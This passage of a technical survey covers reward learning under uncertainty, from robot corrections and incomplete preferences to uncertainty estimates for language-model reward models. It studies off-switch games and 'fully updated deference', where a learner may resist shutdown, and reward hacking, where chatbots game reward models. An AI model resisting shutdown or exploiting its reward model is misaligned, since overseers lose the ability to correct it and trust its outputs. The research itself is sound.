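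Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, argue that keeping a distribution over rewards doesn't solve this problem, because the robot can use the distribution to find the most likely candidate but not to check whether any candidate is right. Their robot arm learned from physical corrections instead of comparisons. In one example, a person pushes the arm away from their body while it carries a cup. The robot measures distance from the table but not from the person. The push also lowers the cup, so the robot infers that the person wants it closer to the table.

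Their remedy compares the actual push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, is large when the person pushed efficiently. If the person mainly wanted a lower cup, they would have pushed straight down. A mostly sideways push gives a small β, which suggests that they wanted something else, and the robot then learns less from it.

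Twelve people tested the method on four tasks. In two of them, the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting. The method significantly reduced regret in those tasks and made no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The robot doesn't discover the missing feature, but only avoids drawing the wrong conclusion. It can't do the same with comparisons because the method relies on a measure of effort, which a click on "A is better" doesn't provide.

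A more general method is to infer how well any candidate reward explains the person's input. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) fix the length of the reward weights and estimate their direction together with the person's apparent consistency. When a demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance, the posterior spread over every direction at the lowest levels of consistency. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification. But Bobu and colleagues warn that the known features may explain an input fairly well by accident, so a missing feature can look like slight noise. This is more likely with a more flexible family of rewards.

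Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. In their simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features still did better than one that followed every order, while a robot with missing features could do worse. They also propose a test for missing features, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it can find weights that make each order, taken alone, the best available action. If it often can't, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. The advice to add features conflicts with the warning by Bobu and colleagues, because every extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order that really depended on something else.

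Choosing questions more carefully solves only part of the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), like *Asking Smarter Questions*, directs questions to features that are still poorly determined. But it assumes a list of candidate features from the start, so it can find a neglected feature only if it is on the list.

### When people compare differently from the model

Even with the right features, the learner may misunderstand how people turn their values into answers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the reward. The proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely. Under a condition that many natural biases satisfy, they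 also prove that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the weights. This is reassuring when c is large, but if some weight barely affects behaviour, c is close to zero and the bound is too loose to help. Hong and colleagues also assume that unlimited ambiguity is absent: the data determine a single best-fitting reward.

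*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harms inference much more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes the person saw both rewards infers that the larger one can't be worth much more to them.

When people compare short clips, the main dispute, raised by Knox and colleagues, is whether they judge each clip by its total reward or by its regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which both clips total −2 but one contains much worse decisions. A model based on total reward predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, while one based on regret predicts that they will prefer the clip with better decisions. *Repairing Reward Functions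 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the two models make the same predictions if the environment is deterministic and people compare complete trajectories with the same start and end. Showing complete trajectories therefore avoids the problem in some tasks.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to change people's answers to fit the model. Participants learned the points for a delivery game on a grid, such as −1 for each move and 50 for reaching the goal, and then compared short paths. The table shows how often their answers matched each model without and with an intervention designed to encourage answers that fit that model.

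| Intervention | People per group | Match with total reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each path's total or regret | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

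Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching is more practical. Its effect carried over to a new game when people were taught to compare totals but not when they were taught to compare regret, perhaps because calculating regret tired them out. Rewording the question was easy but less reliable. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards totals, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved people towards regret instead.

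The interventions usually improved the learned rewards, with one exception. People who had learned to calculate totals answered much as the model assumed, yet the rewards fitted to their answers often produced poor behaviour. Their questions compared random paths, and too few included one path that reached the goal early. The answers therefore didn't determine the constant added to the reward for every step, which affects whether the game is worth finishing. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early improved the results considerably.

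People may also report the rule they were taught instead of what they want. Participants who learned to judge by totals rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiments can't show whether they succeeded, because the researchers supplied the values as points.

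### What the answers can reveal

A learner can detect a failure only if no candidate reward explains the answers well. It can therefore miss the failure when people answer based on regret but it assumes they judge paths by total reward. In a game without chance, the regret of a path is the sum of how far each action falls short of the best one available, so the learner can fit these shortfalls perfectly and mistake them for the reward. With the hard floor, the missing noise feature also went undetected because another value of t explained every answer.

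Contradictions show that something is wrong, but a mistake, a missing feature and a wrong model of choice can all cause them. Repeating a question helps separate these causes. A mistake will often disappear the second time, whereas someone who cares about a missing feature, such as noise, will probably give the same puzzling answer again. A designer can also ask about pairs that seem useless for learning t, such as a pair in which one plan is worse on both speed and care. If the user repeatedly prefers that plan, no t from 0 to 1 can explain it.

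The most direct test is to offer the user two plans with the same speed and care, one over carpet and one over hard floor. For any t, the robot's model predicts that the user is equally likely to pick either plan. If the user picks the carpet nearly every time, the features are missing something that affects the user's choice. However, the designer has to think of varying the floor to run this test.

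## Whether the remaining set means ignorance, unsettled values or disagreement

Even if the coffee robot has all the right features and nobody has answered a question by mistake, the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 can describe three situations. The user may have one definite weight that the robot hasn't learned yet. The user may never have settled how much speed is worth, beyond ruling out weights outside the interval. Or the robot may serve an office of people whose weights differ but all lie in the interval. The algebra is the same in each case, but each calls for a different way of handling the choice between E, the dash, and F, the crawl.

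### When the user has a definite weight

If the robot is merely ignorant of a true t, it can gain by asking before it acts. It can gain in the same way by letting the user stop it, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed with a simple model. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

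If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, this is at least as good as acting at once or switching off, so the robot never gains by disabling its switch. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For the coffee robot, suppose the switch makes it carry out E instead of F. Then U, the advantage of F over E, is 5 − 11t and ranges from 0.6 to −0.5. If t is spread evenly over the interval, going ahead with F is worth 0.05 on average and waiting is worth 0.16. The difference of 0.11 is the value of asking "E or F?", because using the switch is a way of answering that question.

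*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the model to a robot that learns from comparisons. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred, while robots that kept a posterior sometimes did. The simulation mainly confirms what the theory already implied, but it shows that fitting one reward function has a drawback that accuracy tests don't measure.

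### When the reason to defer disappears

A robot that is certain of the reward has nothing to learn from the switch, and it loses by waiting if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the coffee robot knows that t is 0.42, so F is better by 0.38. A user who follows the Bradley-Terry model with the original weights would let F go ahead only 59% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.23, so the robot would do better to ignore the switch. Sometimes we want a robot to do that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

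Learning also removes the reason to defer. Milli and colleagues show that a robot learning from orders obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. This is fine if the robot has the right features, but a robot that lacks one becomes less obedient than it should be. After the office installs a carpet, the robot still expects F to be better by 0.29 for the user who dislikes noise, when E is better by 1.6. If the user tries to stop F, the robot treats the attempt as a mistake.

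AI alignment researchers call the general version the problem of fully updated deference. A learner defers because people's behaviour carries information about the reward, and once it has all that information, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist a shutdown now so that it can later act on what it learns. Making people's behaviour uninformative wouldn't help, because the learner would then never have a reason to defer.

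Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that the fault is a set of candidate rewards that excludes the true one. If the set included the true reward, a learner that stopped deferring would be doing what people want. That seems right, but it means reward uncertainty gives little protection when the set is badly chosen, which is when people would most need the off switch.

The incentive to defer can also fail earlier. Benavoli and colleagues show that if messages carry any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected gain covers the penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds private information, so a user might, for example, stop the crawl without knowing that the floor ahead is wet. In such games, the robot's best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown even when the person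 is perfectly rational, and a limited communication channel can make the robot defer less.

### Values that leave some options unranked

If the user's values are unsettled, "E or F?" has no answer for the robot to discover. The user prefers A to B and C to D, but doesn't prefer either of E and F to the other, and doesn't find them equally good. Such preferences, which economists call incomplete, violate the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory that drops this axiom.

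Aumann's approach looks for a single utility function that gives p a higher average than q whenever the person prefers p to q. For the coffee robot, any t strictly between 0.4 and 0.5 would work. But the function may also give one option a higher average than another when the person doesn't prefer it. For example, t = 0.45 ranks F above E, although the user doesn't prefer F to E, so nobody could recover the user's preferences from that number alone.

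Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep a whole set of utility functions instead. The person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

average of u under p ≥ average of u under q, for every u in the set.

If the functions in the set disagree about which of two options is better, the person has no ranking of those options. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, as long as the possible prizes form a compact set, which any finite list does.

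This set has the same form as a feasible set, but the whole set is the correct description of the user, and its members aren't rival guesses. A 2002 draft of the paper explains that the set is unique except that adding weighted averages of its members changes nothing, so the endpoints, 0.4 and 0.5, describe the coffee user as fully as the whole interval does. It makes no sense to ask whether 0.43 is more likely to be right than 0.47, or to put a posterior over the interval, because the user has no single true weight.

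The robot may then choose any plan that the user's values permit. Benavoli and colleagues discuss two definitions of a permitted plan. The first includes every plan that no other plan beats under all the utilities, which here means E, F and G. The second includes only plans that are best under at least one utility, which excludes G, the moderate plan. There is a good reason to exclude G: the minimax-regret lottery between E and F beats it at every t, so the user definitely prefers the lottery. G was attractive because it protected the user from a wrong guess about t, but for this user there is no correct t to guess.

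Being free to choose either plan is different from finding them equally good. If E and F were equally good, a slight improvement to F would make it better than E. But if F's care rose from 5 to 5.1, F would still be better than E at t = 0.4 and worse at t = 0.5, so the user still wouldn't rank them. A robot that forgets its earlier choices could therefore exchange the improved F for E, and then E for the original F. Each exchange is consistent with the user's values, but the robot ends up with a plan the user likes less than the one it started with.

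### Forced choices look like mistakes

Most preference data come from an interface with two buttons, so people must choose even between options they don't rank. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who has two utilities in mind and combines them with a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x over y under the two utilities, and Δ is their usual weighted average, the person chooses x with a probability of roughly

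Φ(Δ / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and τ measures how much the weight varies. To a learner, this looks like someone who makes mistakes, especially when the two utilities conflict.

Suppose the coffee user settles each choice by picking a t at random from the interval. They would then choose A over B every time, but F over E only 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry learner would infer that F is better by 0.18 and that the user often chooses E by mistake.

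This misreading also affects deference, because a robot that is certain of the reward won't defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" is too strong, since a robot that keeps some uncertainty may still defer to a person who looks inconsistent. But their remedy of letting people answer "both" is sensible and easy to try. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, 100 such choices were enough to learn both utilities, up to changes that leave the choices the same. When incomplete preferences are allowed, deferring to a rational person is again never worse than the robot's other options.

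### Judgements that no single ordering can satisfy

Unsettled values need not come from a lack of thought. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results in population ethics in which several attractive judgements contradict each other. The simplest comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and can be put as a series of changes:

1. Start with a population of people who all have excellent lives.
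2. Make them slightly better off, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem worse.
3. Replace everyone with an equal population of the same size, at a level just above that of the added people. With enough added people, this doesn't seem worse either, because it removes so much inequality.
4. Make everyone slightly better off again, though their lives are still barely worth living. This seems better.

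The last population must then be better than the first. But many people also think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. The four judgements form a cycle, so no reward function agrees with all of them and the feasible set is empty. Eckersley argues that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the same conflict will appear in people's answers.

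Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open and proves that at least two must be. If only one is open, the other three form a chain that decides it. A system could instead hold a probability distribution over complete orderings. Every ordering violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n judgements, this lower bound is 1/n.

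These theorems rule out a system that respects all the judgements and is also certain. A correct ordering may still exist, because one of the judgements may be false, and some philosophers accept that the huge population is better. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a high-stakes system while people disagree about it, and allows that a correct ordering may exist without anyone knowing it. So the argument is a good reason to keep a set, but it is as consistent with ignorance as with unsettled values.

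It also leaves open how the system should act. Eckersley lists several responses to an unranked choice, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and calls none of them ideal. A system with probabilities can act when one option is ahead by a set margin and ask otherwise. If every value of t is equally likely, F has a 55% chance of being better than E, so a coffee robot that required a 20-point lead would ask.

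### Learning values without a correct answer

A more radical view is that value learning shouldn't assume a fixed target. The coffee user may want speed before a meeting and care when visitors are in the corridor. The designer can add features for meetings and visitors, but another circumstance could always change the user's answer. If no stable weight explains these choices, a learner designed to converge on one will treat real changes as noise.

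The alternative is to specify a procedure for choosing when values conflict or change, and to keep its results open to revision. One procedure combines a person's past, present and expected future values. Suppose the user's weight was 0.42 last year, is 0.46 now and will probably be 0.50 next year. Counting the three years equally gives 0.46, so the robot chooses E. Counting last year for 50%, this year for 30% and next year for 20% gives about 0.45, so it chooses F. Someone has to decide how much each year counts, just as someone has to choose a prior.

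Eckersley suggests something similar for learned objectives. A system could treat its comparisons as too sparse and unstable to commit it to any overall order. It would aim for consistency and keep a record of past actions that now look wrong. This suits people whose values really change. However, the designer loses the usual test of success, since there is no true weight to compare with the learned one.

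### One set for many people

Dubra and colleagues point out that groups have incomplete preferences of the same form. If a group prefers one option to another only when every member does, a set of utilities, one for each member, describes the group's preferences. The same set could therefore describe either an undecided person or a divided committee, although the two call for different treatment.

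Suppose eleven people share the coffee robot, with weights spread evenly over the interval. Six prefer F and five prefer E. Asking one of them reveals only what that person wants. If the robot chooses F every day, the same five people lose each time. A fairer arrangement is six crawls and five dashes in every eleven errands, which gives everyone an average reward of 2.73. Calling this fairer assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to each person, which comparisons can't establish.

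Halpern, Micha and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They train several reward models and give each a share α, with the shares adding up to 1. The ensemble's prediction for a pair of answers is

p̂ = the total share of the reward models that score the first answer higher.

Let p* be the fraction of people who prefer the first of two answers, and p̂ the fraction of reward models in the ensemble that score it higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε. Disagreement between the reward models then represents disagreement between people, not uncertainty about what any one person wants.

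For the coffee office, an ensemble might give t = 0.42 a share of 6/11 and t = 0.48 a share of 5/11. It predicts the split between E and F exactly, and it correctly predicts that everyone prefers A to B and C to D. But on a pair of plans that divides people at t = 0.43, eight of the eleven people would be above 0.43, while the ensemble predicts five. Adding reward functions to the ensemble would reduce such errors.

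Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed to bring the squared error down to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. If we draw k people at random, as in an opinion poll, and use their reward functions, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), so at least one group of k people has an error that small. Twenty-five reward functions can therefore bring ε down to 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, however many people there are. Finding a good ensemble is harder than proving that one exists, because nobody observes a person's whole reward function. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with all the fractions known.

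In practice, they train the reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error the earlier ones leave. They tested this on four datasets in which the average majority ranged from 63% to 84%. Ensembles of two to four models predicted the votes on new prompts better than any single ordering could, and the gains levelled off at around six models. The models also differed from one another, with correlations between their rankings ranging from −0.33 to 0.69 on the most divided dataset.

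Beating a single ordering is easier than it sounds because a single ordering has to predict 100% for one side, so its squared error on a 75–25 split is at least 0.0625. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 75%, and the experiment doesn't show that the ensemble predicts votes better than that. The ensemble does provide several reward functions for training different chatbots, but Halpern and colleagues only compared how the reward models ranked 100 sampled answers to each prompt, without training the chatbots. The labels in the largest dataset came from models' scores, not from people.

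They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views with only a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weakest where people disagree most. When the majority averages 63% across pairs, even the best single reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person at least 37% of the time. No reward model then counts as extreme unless the theorem's limit on squared error is above 0.25, and an ensemble that split evenly on every pair would never exceed 0.25.

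A developer can show all the resulting chatbots' answers, merge them into one, let each user pick a chatbot, or choose one at random with probability equal to its share. Random choice would give the coffee office six crawls for every five dashes, on average. Halpern and colleagues don't recommend mirroring the population on highly contested or sensitive questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

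### Telling the readings apart

Suppose many annotators each answer "E or F?" once, anonymously, and 55% choose F. They may share one weight and make mistakes, have unsettled values and pick a weight on the spot, or have fixed weights that differ. If the weights people pick on the spot have the same distribution as the fixed ones, unsettled values and disagreement produce the same percentages for every pair. No amount of such data can then tell them apart, though other tests can help.

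| Test | One shared weight, with mistakes | Unsettled values | Different fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the differences between E and F ten times as large | Share choosing F rises to 86% | Stays at 55% | Stays at 55% |
| Ask the same people again | Some switch | Some switch | Nobody switches |
| Add a "can't decide" button | Rarely used when the differences are large | Still used when the differences are large | Rarely used |

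None of these is conclusive. The 86% comes from the Bradley-Terry model, but someone who misreads questions may not read more carefully when the stakes rise. Annotators who change their answers after a few days, as many do, may be careless or have unsettled values. Consistent answers are ambiguous too, since a person may form a preference while answering and then stick to it. Benavoli and colleagues note that people may decline to choose because two options look too similar rather than because their values conflict.

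Even when people disagree, pairwise percentages may not show how. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would in a group where all six possible rankings are equally common. But Y is nobody's favourite in the first group and the favourite of a third of the second. The coffee office avoids this problem only because its members differ in a single number. For each value of t, the robot can find a pair of plans that divides people at that value, and the percentages then give the full distribution of weights.

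Developers often discard evidence that would help distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues note that many datasets reduce several people's votes to one majority label. Keeping the individual votes, repeating some questions to the same people and offering a "can't decide" button would provide much more of this evidence. But even if the coffee robot had all eleven weights exactly right, someone would still have to decide whether it should crawl every day, as the majority prefers, or the office should take turns.

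## Uncertainty in the reward models of language models

The coffee robot's feasible set is an interval because only one number is unknown. The reward model behind a chatbot has millions or billions of adjustable parameters, and nobody can write down the set of parameter values that fit a given collection of comparisons, so developers estimate its spread indirectly. Some train several reward models and look at where their scores differ. Others train one and calculate how far its parameters could move without fitting the comparisons much worse. They want this estimate mainly because a chatbot trained against a reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

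### Overoptimisation

Training a chatbot against a reward model raises its score, but after a while the answers often stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. After training a chatbot for a long time, they asked it to name a company that gives back to the community, and it replied with repetitive phrases about ensuring quality, integrity and compliance. The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model scored it −0.9.

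Many experiments on overoptimisation follow a design from work by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from them, the chatbot trains against the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. This is cheap and gives the experimenter a known true reward, but the gold model may have faults that a person wouldn't have.

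Another cause, besides accidentally high scores, is that the chatbot's answers change during training. The comparisons usually cover answers from the original chatbot, so the reward model becomes less reliable as the new answers grow less like those. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tracked this in a summarisation task in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As training went on, the reward model's accuracy on the chatbot's current answers fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

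Researchers measure how far training has moved a chatbot by its KL divergence from the original, which is zero if both give every answer the same probability. A developer can also skip the training, sample n answers and return the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, produces a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. In one experiment by Ono and colleagues, the gold score under ordinary reinforcement learning peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell. A remedy that works for best-of-n may therefore fail in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot moves much further from the original.

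### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task, usually with different random seeds. If one member mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, the others may not. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They evaluated the results with a gold model and found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation.

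Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For example, the largest summarisation models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Despite their similar accuracy, when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

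Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors and overrated the answers that the others scored highest. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. On the summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the original chatbot's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single run and 85.3% with one reward model.

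Even the better ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. In the human data for a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the answers were lists. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length, and in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers that are hard to rank but underestimate it for answers unlike the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

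### Scores without a common zero

Pairwise comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and each member of an ensemble can learn a different constant. The constant is harmless in a single reward model, but differences between members' constants can badly distort the minimum or variance of their scores. Disagreement between members therefore means little until their scores have a common zero.

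Suppose two reward models score answers to the same prompt. Both give a typical answer a score of 0 and answer P a score of 1, but the first model gives answer Q a 2 and the second gives it a 0. Adding 10 to all of the first model's scores for this prompt, or subtracting 10 from them, doesn't change its predictions about which answer people prefer.

| Constant added to the first model | Scores for P | Variance for P | Scores for Q | Variance for Q |
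|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 and 1 | 25 | 12 and 0 | 36 |
| −10 | −9 and 1 | 25 | −8 and 0 | 16 |

In the last row, a variance penalty favours Q, the answer the models disagree about. The minimum also fails, because when the constant is 10 the second model always gives the lowest score, and the ensemble ranks answers as that model alone would. Only the mean avoids these problems, because it ranks P and Q as equal in every row.

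Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty during training on

(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt x. The penalty pulls the midpoint of the two scores towards zero in every member. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, calls this step crucial and says that developers often overlook it.

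Subtracting each member's average score over a batch of answers to the same prompt would also work. Either way, the choice of zero affects which answers look uncertain. If the developer had set Q to zero in both models, the models' scores would have differed for P and for the typical answer.

### One formula for three kinds of pessimism

Coste and colleagues' three rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. Let p be the distribution of an answer's possible rewards, for example the scores of the ensemble's members with equal weight on each. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q but pays for the change. The price is β times the KL divergence of Q from p, so the pessimistic reward is

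min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·E_Q[log(Q/p)] }.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one reward to another can't lower the total, so r + β log(Q/p) must be the same for every possible reward. This gives

Q(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, and does so more strongly when β is small. Under this Q, log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log C. Putting that back into the total cancels the two E_Q[r] terms and leaves −β log C, so

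pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Suppose eight of ten members give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. With β = 1, the adversary raises the total weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the weighted average to −1.73. Adding the penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives a pessimistic reward of −0.46.

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford any change and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, changes cost almost nothing and the formula gives the minimum. The variance penalty comes from writing the formula as a series,

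μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a bell curve every term after the second is zero, so a variance penalty with a coefficient of 1/(2β) is exactly right. For other distributions it is an approximation, which can be poor. The variance in this example is 2.56.

| β | Pessimistic formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
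| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty gives a reward far below the lowest score from any member. A bell curve has a long tail of bad outcomes, and the penalty charges for that tail although no member predicted it. (Dividing by nine instead of ten when calculating the variance, as Hahami and colleagues do, would give −0.22 and −13.0 in the last two rows.)

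Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles because the later terms are hard to estimate. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. They also suggest that developers can reuse the β that RLHF already applies to the penalty for leaving the reference policy. That seems unwise at the values developers use. Ono and colleagues, for example, mostly set it to 0.01. In the example above, the formula would then give −1.98, almost the minimum, and the variance penalty would give −126.8. Hahami and colleagues allow the two settings to differ, but the developer then has to choose how pessimistic to be.

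Pessimism doesn't follow from the mathematics either. A related derivation in the same paper reverses the signs and gives β log E_p[e^(r/β)], under which uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. In the example, its value is 1.78 at β = 1. The case for pessimism comes from experience with overoptimisation, where the errors that matter are those that make scores too high.

Applying pessimism to each answer separately is also more cautious than the maximin rule. A chatbot samples its answers, much as the coffee robot's lottery chooses between E and F. That lottery gives every user an expected reward of 2.73. But scoring each plan at its own worst t gives 2.4 for E and 2.5 for F, so the lottery seems to be worth only 2.45, and the robot picks G instead, at 2.6. The robot is guarding against an impossible user, whose t is 0.4 whenever it draws E and 0.5 whenever it draws F. Ono and colleagues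 accept this extra caution in their method. They show that with a single adversary for the whole policy, the correction no longer separates answers with reliable scores from those without.

### Uncertainty from a single network

Training five or ten large reward models takes a lot of compute, so other methods estimate uncertainty from a single model. The most common is the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable parameters, measures how sharply the posterior curves downwards there, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve with the same peak and curvature.

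The coffee robot example shows how accurate the bell curve approximation is. The prior on t is uniform from 0 to 1, and the user answers as if the weights were ten times as long. After the two answers, the posterior peaks at t = 0.453. The matching bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.054 and puts 65% of the probability between 0.4 and 0.5, while the true posterior puts 75% there. The true posterior falls faster on both sides of the peak than the bell curve, so the approximation slightly overstates the uncertainty.

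In a large network, even the curvature matrix is too big to compute in full, because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the method only to a small set of extra weights that they add to the network and fine-tune, called a LoRA adapter. If Σ is the covariance of the bell curve over these weights, and g lists how much an answer's score changes as each weight changes, the variance of the score is gᵀΣg. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of this variance, or of its square root, from the score.

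The test used a very small reward model, with 70 million parameters, and 12,500 sampled answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Picking answers by the plain score eventually lowered the gold score as the number of samples grew. The uncertainty penalty helped considerably, and its two versions performed about equally. But the test used best-of-n sampling, which can't move the chatbot's answers very far from what it would normally produce.

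A cheaper version treats only the last layer as uncertain. If z is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, the uncertainty of the score has a simple formula:

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and λ is the strength of the prior. The full Laplace formula also gives more weight to comparisons that are hard for the model to predict, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation. An answer's reward is uncertain if its representation points in a direction in which the compared answers rarely differed.

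The zero-point problem also arises here, in another form. H contains only differences between answers to the same prompt, so anything those answers share stays uncertain, although it can't affect which answer is better. Ono and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by replacing z with its deviation from the average over several answers to the prompt, which cancels the shared part.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, instead train a network to output a score and a measure of confidence for each answer. Together, the outputs for two answers define a distribution over the probability that people prefer the first. The network also takes example comparisons as input along with the prompt, so a developer can change how it scores answers without retraining it. With more examples, its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose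 from 60.5% to 70.8%. Its calibration error on moral dilemmas was lower than that of a language model used as a judge.

Hong and colleagues also prove that complete certainty is never optimal under the training objective. With a uniform prior and one of the settings they tried, the ideal prediction for a comparison in the training data is 2/3 with one example and 17/18 with sixteen. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit has no such limit. But the ideal confidence in the theorem depends only on the prior, the settings and the number of examples, so it is the same for every pair. The theorem therefore rules out extreme confidence but doesn't show that the network will be less confident about unfamiliar answers.

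### Checking the estimates

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data:

- 20 small networks, each reading the output of one frozen language model
- eight LoRA adapters, each of which adjusts the whole language model
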